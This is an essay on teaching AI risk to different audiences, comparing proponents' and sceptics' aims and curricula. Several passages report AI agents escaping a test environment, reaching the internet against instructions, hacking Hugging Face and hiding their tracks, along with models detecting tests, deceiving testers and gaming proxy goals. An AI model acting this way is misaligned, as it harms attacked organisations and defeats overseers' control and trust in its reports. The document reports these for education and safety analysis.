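# Teaching the public, policymakers and developers about AI risk: aims, content and disputes

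## AI risk, the audiences for teaching about it, and the two camps

Education about AI risk teaches how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and what people can do about it. Examples include a school lesson on cloned voices, a briefing for a minister, and a graduate seminar on how to train a model safely. People who fear catastrophe from AI and people who think that fear is overblown both call for such teaching, but they want different things taught, partly because "AI risk" covers very different kinds of harm.

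### What counts as AI risk

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI, and the harm can come about in four ways.

Misuse is deliberate. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). AI can also malfunction without anyone intending harm, such as when a chatbot confidently gives a patient false advice about a medicine.

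Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The example here has to be hypothetical, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one in September 2026 when he warned about swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision. Rai (2026), in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, reports Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over large parts of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

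Gradual damage to society comes from many ordinary uses of AI, none of them an accident or a crime. For example, if firms use AI for work they used to give to junior writers, fewer people get a first writing job.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote to help policymakers, divides the same risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and includes loss of control under malfunctions. For teaching, it helps to treat loss of control separately because most of the disagreement is about it. Hardly anyone disputes that criminals use AI or that chatbots make things up.

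The evidence is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity robust, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape control. By the end of November the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, was more concerned. It told the prime minister that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, though the institute also said it remained highly uncertain. On gradual harm, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career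 workers in exposed occupations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* still lists the changes in employment and education as emerging.

Existential risk from AI, the most extreme kind of AI risk, is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. A harm can be catastrophic and still be far less severe than this.

AI safety is research and practice that aims to prevent deliberate or accidental harm from AI systems. Some definitions are narrower. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a system's safety in terms of misuse and malfunction, which leaves out the junior writers. Alignment is the narrower task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. An aligned system can still do great harm if its user intends harm, and the term doesn't specify whose intentions count when the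 developer, the user and everyone else want different things. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill that people need to use AI, judge it and make decisions about it. Someone can be highly AI-literate, and quick to spot a fabricated citation, without ever having heard of alignment.

### Three audiences

The three main audiences for teaching about AI risk are the public, policymakers and developers. Developers here include researchers, engineers, the companies that build AI models and products, and students training to join them. The best evidence on how these groups differ comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that MIT hosts on its AI risk site. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries how bad various AI risks could get, whom each would hit hardest and who is responsible for dealing with them.

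The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, then see how the others answered and why, and may revise their answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

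MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the study, defines seven roles, most of which correspond to the three audiences. The public includes AI users and "affected stakeholders", people whom AI decisions affect even if they never use a chatbot. Policymakers are governance actors, a role that includes regulators and standards bodies. Developers have two roles, one for those who build general-purpose models and one for those who build specialised systems.

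Experts scored each role's vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. Users and affected stakeholders received 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. For responsibility, affected stakeholders received only 2 or 3 on most risks, while general-purpose developers and governance actors received 4 or 5. One participant objected to giving the public more of the burden because affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The paper is less consistent about users, whose responsibility is moderate at most in the results section but moderate to high across many risks in the discussion.

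Saeri and colleagues combined three things under "responsibility" (who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct causes the harm), so a teacher cannot tell from a high score which of them the experts had in mind. They also concede that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data will not settle. Among the experts, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. That second bias probably affects the study's severity estimates more than its ranking of who should act. The ranking is also what one would expect from other industries. In aviation, for example, passengers are harmed when aircraft fail, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing those failures.

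Experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carry on as now. "Catastrophic" here meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction, so a lesson that quotes the 10% without the threshold will mislead students.

The audiences need different lessons because the people who suffer harm and the people who can act to prevent it are not the same. A retired nurse cannot retrain a model, but she can learn to ring her grandson back before she sends him money, and she can ask a candidate for office what he would do about AI. An official who drafts a testing rule has to understand what tests miss. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a test may fail to reveal a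 dangerous capability. An engineer needs to know that too, and how to build a better test.

Some people and organizations fall between the groups. In the study's terms, a bank that buys a model to screen loan applicants is a "deployer". It doesn't build the model or write laws, but it decides where the model is used.

### Proponents of concern and sceptics

Proponents of concern (proponents for short) hold that catastrophic risk from advanced AI is serious enough to need action now. Their central worry is superintelligence, AI far smarter than all humans. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of the danger, gave the basic argument in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He said that companies aim to build superintelligent AI, that nobody knows how to do that safely, and that with current methods "it would go catastrophically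 wrong".

Proponents need not think catastrophe is likely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. Scher reports that the median estimate among AI researchers surveyed by the project AI Impacts is also something like 10%, with no time frame. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. Even the lowest of these figures would be an intolerable risk for a bridge or a vaccine, which is much of the proponents' case. The weakness of this case is that the estimates can't be checked against any past cases of superintelligence.

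Sceptics doubt that catastrophic risk is likely, near or the right priority. Their reasons differ, so teaching their views as one position is a mistake.

Some think superintelligence is not coming, at least not from the companies now promising it. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine, that it would require many key innovations, and that making large language models (the systems behind chatbots) bigger will not supply them. The companies answer that their models will design better models. Newport thinks futurists have told this story since the 1960s, and that it lets them skip the technical details.

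A reader replied under Newport's essay that leading models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Another reader answered that such tests check well-contained knowledge and do not measure raw intelligence. If the first reader is right, a jump of that size makes it harder to say with confidence that superintelligence is "many innovations away", though a test score does not show that anyone knows how to build it. Newport thinks the companies' belief in superintelligence makes them reckless, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and wants outside intervention.

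Others treat AI as an ordinary technology that spreads slowly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even major technologies such as electricity as ordinary. They argue that a new capability in a laboratory has to become a product, and then firms, hospitals and courts have to rearrange their work around it. They expect this to take decades, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Kapoor still expects AI to give attackers a temporary edge over cyber defenders in the next few years, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian digest of a WIRED article.

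A third group puts present and concrete harms first. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in the same article that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while specific technical dangers don't get the rigorous assessment they need. For example, she fears catastrophic failures if operators use AI models in nuclear systems. TVW reports a related complaint that talk of doomsday distracts from immediate harms and could produce rules that favour the tech giants over smaller rivals. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown and says that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

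The two camps overlap in their concern about concentration of power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named concentration of power and loss of human control as two major risks when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, as Rai reports. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who wants the most advanced work to slow down, also warns about concentrated power.

Many people fit neither camp. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said too little is known to give a number.

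Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an online survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 52% thought that AI at the level of a well-trained human still needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is close to Newport's premise. Yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. One person could hold all three opinions without contradiction. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough.

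The wider public is just as hard to sort into the two camps. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of US adults held that view. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

### Courses, campaigns and advocacy

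People use "education" loosely for three activities: courses, public information campaigns and advocacy. A course takes learners through material over time and lets them argue with it. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, runs online courses on AI safety in which small groups discuss set readings with a facilitator. A public information campaign sends one or two simple messages to a very large number of people. The US Federal Trade Commission did this on a small scale in March 2023, when it warned consumers that scammers can clone a relative's voice from a short audio clip. Advocacy tries to bring about a particular decision. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led the MisAnthropic Statement, which attacked Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according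 to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

Teaching about AI risk can overlap with advocacy. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter explains AI to readers without a technical background, but one issue, *AISN #86*, also publicised the Center's petition. In November 2026, the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic posted "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones" on X, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reported it to Indian readers as news. The post both informs and exhorts its readers, and a sceptic would call it advocacy from the first line. The difference between teaching and advocacy matters most when someone claims success, because a petition needs people's agreement, while a course can succeed with a student who ends up disagreeing with the teacher.

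### How the subject reached a mass audience

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News notes that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. An opinion piece on Common Dreams says the post got 153 million views in 36 hours. Within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down; members of Congress had been proposing bills on AI safety since July. The attention has lasted. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November Andy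 Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee it was "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since he took office in July, and that on the same day Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

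## What education about AI risk is meant to achieve

Nearly everyone who argues about AI risk favours education, but they mean very different things by it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he sorts objections to that view into six categories, then considers what would reduce "AI risk denialism" among AI researchers. He writes that education seems to be the only solution. Since sceptics recommend education too, he concludes that "all sides agree on importance of education".

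### Two calls for education

Yampolskiy's evidence that sceptics agree is one sentence from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Eric Horvitz, then the society's president, set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the well-known AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni among the panel's members. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of altering genes.

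*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It also wanted to explain why scientists felt comfortable and to educate people outside the field about the promise of AI.

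Both the panel and Yampolskiy call for education, but the panel wanted the public to be less afraid, while Yampolskiy wants AI researchers to be more afraid and complains that they lack "an adequate amount of fear". He partly acknowledges this difference by proposing to "update and de-bias" the panel's sentence, for instance by changing the scientists' "comfort" to their "position".

Yampolskiy also leaves out the end of the sentence, where the panel pairs its outreach with "a re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns about its victims. Yampolskiy gives the panel as an example right after describing "deniers" who reject any concern about AI, a description that doesn't fit its members.

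The panel's reassurance did not last. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw no urgent need for action and thought the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, he writes, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. A teacher who had presented the panel's view as settled would have had to correct it by about 2014.

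Yampolskiy's hope rests on his belief that an intelligent person can hardly read the best work on AI risk and stay unconvinced. This is a version of the deficit model, the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack information. In a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) also attribute the lack of urgency to "a lack of education". Yet in the 2021 paper Yampolskiy also says that many AI researchers are sceptical because their careers, funding and stock options depend on building AI freely. If he is right, giving them more to read will not help much. Soon after calling education the only solution, he lists other remedies, taken from Seth Baum, including damage to sceptics' reputations.

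### Scepticism as a political tool, and as misinformation

Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, he describes how the tobacco industry sowed doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation, and asks whether companies or researchers could use doubt about superintelligence in the same way. He concluded that a few already did, though far less than with climate change. Some AI researchers seemed to profess doubt to protect their field's reputation and funding, while AI companies showed only hints of the tactic. Baum thought it could work very well if anyone tried it in earnest, because uncertainty about a future technology is so hard to resolve.

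Yampolskiy borrows a distinction from this work between intellectual scepticism, which seeks the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. The distinction is sound but hard to use in a classroom, because an honest professor and a lobbyist can make the same argument, and students still have to decide whether it is a good one.

The other paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), discusses remedies for misinformation. Baum prefers preventing misinformation to correcting it because false beliefs are hard to dislodge. In one line of experiments, people read a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still cited the chemicals as the cause.

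Baum would begin by educating prominent people. American climate scientists ran courses for television weather presenters, who knew about weather but often doubted global warming, and he thinks AI researchers outside the safety field are in a similar position. He expects better results with people who have not yet made up their minds.

For people who won't be persuaded, Baum suggests putting their reputations at risk. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a random group of US state legislators, warning them of the harm they could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making false statements. Those legislators went on to make fewer false statements than the others. Baum proposes spreading the message that the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote *Enlightenment Now*, is "unenlightened about AI". But he warns that public criticism can damage relations with people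 who might build superintelligence, and that professional contrarians enjoy it.

He also recommends warning people about a false claim, and why others spread it, before they hear it. He wants experts to work towards a consensus and then publicise it. Studies of climate communication have found that people across the political spectrum accept the science more readily when they hear that scientists agree.

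Baum's clearest example of misinformation is a claim about the present that anyone could check, so it avoids the objection that a contested forecast cannot be called misinformation. Pinker wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. A survey had already counted 45 such projects, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

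Nobody has yet established whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Baum replies that misinformation includes claims that people "later" find to be false. Superintelligence either will or will not be built, so one side must already be spreading misinformation. This is true, but it doesn't help a teacher, who can't know which side it is. Shaming a misinformer or warning students about a falsehood only makes sense once somebody has established what is false. Many forecasts are also probabilities, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has not told a falsehood if humanity survives.

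Baum concedes most of this. He writes that experts have "rather little consensus" on superintelligence and disagree even about whether it is possible. He thinks legal penalties suit the subject badly, partly because much of the correct information can't be established rigorously. He takes no side on the open questions and suggests sympathetic ways to approach both camps, including telling people who worry about catastrophe that superintelligence "may not be such a large risk after all". His methods are reasonable for errors like Pinker's, but using them on forecasts would let whoever runs the campaign decide which honest opinions to punish.

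### Six aims

People who teach about AI risk, or want others to, have at least six different aims.

Baum's aim is the closest to informed democratic choice. He wants decisions about superintelligence to rest on good information, and he thinks the public matters because it votes for governments that might regulate AI and buys from the companies that build it. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* raises a similar concern. It argues that only two opinions now reach the public, that AI has a good chance of killing everyone and that such warnings are just marketing, and calls this "a recipe for terrible policy decisions". People in both camps can share Baum's aim because it doesn't require voters to reach any particular conclusion.

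Self-protection is the least controversial aim. The US Federal Trade Commission pursued it when it warned consumers about scams that use cloned voices. Such a campaign succeeds if people lose less money to fraud, regardless of their views on superintelligence.

Yampolskiy wants to raise concern, especially among researchers, so that everyone involved takes enough precautions. Nikola Jurkovic's warning to his loved ones had the same purpose but was meant for a wider audience.

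The 2009 panel mostly wanted to reassure people and encourage them to adopt AI and benefit from it. Baum quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who told readers "Do not be fearful of AI" and worried that exaggerated claims would bring stifling regulation, then disappointment and a collapse in funding. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks the leading laboratories to behave like "normal consumer product companies" that explain the benefits of their tools and justify the costs. He accuses them of "doom trolling" and says companies can build very useful products without heading towards existential harm.

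One aim of education about AI risk is to recruit safety researchers. Yampolskiy says the field needs more "human capital", and a course like BlueDot Impact's serves this aim when some of its students go on to work in AI safety. If five students in a hundred do so, a recruiter may consider the course a success, even if the other ninety-five forget everything they learned.

The last aim is professional responsibility among developers. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on them to show that their systems are safe for as long as people use them, though he admits that this is a very high standard, like proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone. Baum uses a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as an example of what developers need to understand. Bostrom worries that a superintelligent AI could trick its testers into believing it is safe, while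 Goertzel expects testers to catch a dangerous system before it becomes clever enough to deceive them. A company that accepts the wrong view could badly misjudge how safe its product is. Sceptics have little reason to oppose this aim. The 2009 panel wanted better ways to verify how systems behave, and Heidy Khlaaf wants more rigorous assessment of specific dangers.

Some of these aims conflict. A hospital that wants patients to use its chatbot will stress how often the chatbot is right, while a nurse who wants patients to protect themselves will tell them to check every dose. Raising concern also conflicts with informed choice, though less obviously. If a teacher with one hour on superintelligence spends ten minutes on Newport's argument that nobody knows how to build it, some students will leave less worried. She has a reason to cut the argument if she wants to raise concern, but she has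 to keep it if she wants informed voters. Yampolskiy urges safety researchers to be "non-compromising in their position" to widen the range of opinions that society treats as respectable. That may be good advice for a campaigner, but a teacher who followed it would leave out arguments the class should hear.

### Whether talk of danger is advertising

Much of the material for lessons on AI risk comes from companies that sell AI, and many critics think those companies warn about their products to promote them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) describes the financial logic that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone is also worth a massive share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) makes much the same charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

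The best version I would put in front of a class is Parmy Olson's.

Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (also published in The Straits Times as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*), argues that AI companies' warnings about their own products work as marketing. In 2019 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous. The company later released it, and the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI. Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their argument, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. She saw the same technique in April 2026, when Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, gave only selected companies access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in operating systems.

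Sam Altman of OpenAI called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. OpenAI soon released a security tool of its own and restricted access to that too.

Other critics focus less on sales. Emily Bender, quoted in UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Kayser-Bril (2026) reverses Baum's tobacco comparison in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He writes that cigarette companies answered unwelcome findings by asking for more research, whereas the big AI companies flood the public with potential future risks.

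The main reply is that these warnings would be terrible marketing. Big Technology points out that they invite pauses and slowdowns just when the companies need to grow fast enough to justify their valuations. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research. The warnings don't seem to attract customers either. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The worry is also older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that concerns about extinction go back decades, though he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

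This reply refutes the claim that the warnings are only marketing. It is weaker against Olson's argument, because the voters who dislike AI are not the investors and corporate customers a company most wants to impress, and neither side offers data on how warnings affect sales. However, Olson wrote three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is now harder to dismiss a warning about AI and hacking by citing her precedent, GPT-2, where nothing happened.

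A company can profit from a warning that is true. Likewise, the motives that each camp sees in the other don't make its claims false. Yampolskiy thinks sceptics are protecting their incomes, while The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter by a sceptic, says well-informed people predict doom because they have incentives to. Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances and book deals, and rightly adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Insiders may also know something outsiders don't, because the laboratories work with models they have not yet released, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. A teacher who quotes Dario Amodei on the dangers of AI should mention that he sells it and look for a second source that doesn't, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

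### One break-in, three lessons

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a lesson's content depends on its aim. OpenAI was testing its agents in a closed environment. According to Phillips, the agents got out, reached the internet against explicit instructions, worked together on the attack and tried to hide what they had done. Big Technology says they were pursuing a goal connected with the test, with some of their guardrails off.

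A teacher who wants to raise concern would start with how the agents disobeyed and covered their tracks. She might then ask what such agents could do with robots instead of websites. Big Technology asks this too, but says that any answer is speculation for now. She will be tempted to leave out that caveat. She could finish by presenting the Sanders and Casar bill as the remedy.

A teacher who wants to reassure students would start with the test and the missing guardrails, and explain that a homework chatbot works under different conditions. The teacher could spend the rest of the hour on Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic works with technology firms to protect software from attacks by Mythos. The students might never hear that the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

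To make informed democratic choices, students need both sets of facts and a decision to argue about. They could debate whether companies should be free to run such tests and who should check that the closed environment is really closed. The class could read the Sanders and Casar proposal alongside Yann LeCun's warning that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger. Each student would then write the best case for the side they reject.

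Every sentence in all three lessons could be true. The teachers differ in where they start, what they leave out and when they stop.

### Telling informing from persuading

Accuracy is therefore not enough to make a lesson informative. A better test is whether the teacher would be satisfied with a student who understands everything and still disagrees. Yampolskiy wants fewer sceptics, so he would have to count a well-read sceptic as a failure. The 2009 panel would likewise have had to count as a failure anyone who listened to the scientists' reasons for comfort and kept worrying.

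The lesson should also present opposing views in a form their holders would accept. Yampolskiy's survey is a useful catalogue of objections, but he answers most of them in a few lines and calls others too weak to be worth describing, so few sceptics would recognise their best arguments in it. The simplest check is to show the lesson to someone who disagrees with the teacher before the class sees it. Yampolskiy proposes a similar check for research, in which juries of scientists from outside the field would judge the evidence, because safety researchers have biases too. He acknowledges that he would benefit if the field flourished, and that as a human being he would also benefit from not being exterminated.

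Students should be able to tell facts, guesses and value judgments apart. The break-in at Hugging Face is documented. A 10% chance of extinction is a guess, and Big Technology warns that the percentage makes it look like mathematics. Whether a 10% chance would be tolerable is a question of values. Teachers need to present two sides only when a question is open. Baum points out that journalists spread misinformation for years by giving equal time to people who denied that smoking causes cancer. Similarly, a lesson on cloned voices needn't include the view that they don't exist.

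Yampolskiy passes on advice about what makes audiences take AI risk seriously, such as mentioning that Stephen Hawking was worried. A teacher who wants to inform students instead chooses examples that are typical or explain something, even if others would frighten or reassure the class more.

Finally, a teacher who aims to inform can say what would change the lesson. In 2009 the panel could have told the public that its reassurance depended on slow progress, and that a breakthrough in machine perception would be a reason to reconsider it. People who had learned this would have known how to interpret the news five years later.

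## What should be taught, and which parts are disputed

Proponents and sceptics already teach much of the same material. Four sources that a teacher could use today show where the two groups overlap and differ. BlueDot Impact's course on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the Center for AI Safety's textbook come from proponents. The sceptical sources are Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *The AI Con* (2025), a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna.

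### Four sets of teaching materials

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a free 25-hour online course that people take over five days or five weeks. Each of its five units has three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour group discussion.

BlueDot Impact's outline from September 2026 starts with the race to build AGI and the Hugging Face break-in. The second unit covers what drives progress, and the third covers how AI could do great harm, with lessons on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. A lesson called "Examining the objections" comes near the end of the fourth unit, after participants have studied the dangers and the strategies for dealing with them. In the last unit, they plan how to contribute.

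BlueDot says openly that it aims to build a workforce for the transition to advanced AI. It advertises the course to people who already doubt that the builders of AGI have a serious plan, and it promises them "an opinion on which threats matter", which assumes that some do. No lesson title mentions discrimination, working conditions or pollution.

The readings change often. In February 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* included a text on the common ground between Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In April, a lesson on the intelligence explosion in *Unit 2* listed that text as optional and "The Most Important Time in History Is Now" as a main reading. Some busy participants probably skipped the optional readings and finished the lesson without reading a sceptic's view.

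The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) is much broader. It starts with catastrophic risks, which Hendrycks divides into malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and "rogue AIs". It also covers law, fairness, wellbeing and the distribution of AI's benefits. Readers need no technical background. They learn methods from older fields, such as how safety engineers deal with rare disasters and how game theorists explain why rivals fail to cooperate.

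A sceptic would find more to use in this book than in BlueDot's course, but the book has no chapter devoted to arguing that the catastrophes in chapter 1 are unlikely. The launch post, Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, promises to explain "why many experts are concerned", but not why other experts aren't.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, states a worldview and doesn't answer every counterargument. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and slower damage to society. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities. This is a large gap for anyone teaching from the essay alone. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

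Bender and Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing label for many kinds of automation. Most of their book concerns what companies and institutions do with it now, in workplaces, public services, art, journalism and science. They see predictions of doom and paradise as two versions of the same hype. Readers will learn to ask what a product does and who gains from it, but not how to judge whether an AI agent could break out of a test.

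| Topic | BlueDot course | Center for AI Safety textbook | Narayanan and Kapoor | Bender and Hanna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | A main route to harm | One of four main risks | A speculative risk | A distraction |
| Misuse | Biological attacks, authoritarian rule | One of four main risks | Serious, but the best defences lie outside the model | Mostly harm by companies and institutions |
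| Present harms | In no lesson title | Sections on fairness, law and distribution | More important than catastrophe, if AI is normal | The main subject |
| Pace of change | Possibly very fast | A section on the speed of development | Decades | Doubt that general intelligence is on the way |
| Remedies | Pacing and other strategies, careers in safety | Safety engineering, governance at every level | Resilience: many defences spread across society | Questions, refusal, regulation |

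Both sceptical texts came out in the first half of 2025, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. BlueDot had a lesson on the break-in by September 2026. If a teacher pairs the newest BlueDot readings with a sceptical book from 2025, the sceptics will seem to have no answer to recent events only because they wrote earlier.

### A common core

Both camps could teach how companies train models. Programmers write the rules that older software follows, whereas a machine learning model picks up patterns from examples they supply. With chatbots, the company then adjusts the model using feedback from people and other AI systems. Students who understand this will see why a developer can't fix a false answer by deleting a line of code.

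They could also agree on why models make mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already noticed.

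In another of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to score points by circling one area and hitting the same targets forever, so it never finished the race. Proponents teach the same kind of failure. Hendrycks' textbook covers it as "proxy gaming", and MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, spends a session on the gap between the goals people intend and the goals they specify. The boat example belongs in the common core without a forecast attached, because the camps disagree about what it implies for future AI. Proponents see a small version of a possible disaster, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that agents built this way would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

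Both sides also agree that misuse is a risk. To trick an employee into giving up a password, an attacker might have a model collect public information about her and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email filters and staff training. Many proponents would also restrict the models, so the choice of defence should be taught as disputed, though the attack itself belongs in the core material.

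Teachers should be careful about using the argument that AI spreads slowly to reassure students. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy. They judge misuse risk by whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Documented incidents are the best material for a mixed class, provided the teacher distinguishes what happened from what it means. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on Dubach's personal blog, shows how to do this. Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents over roughly four and a half days. He separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. A teacher could put these in three columns on a whiteboard.

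OpenAI ran the test and also held much of the evidence. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called on the company to share far more information, according to a news report from 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports a month later, so a lesson written in July would now need revision.

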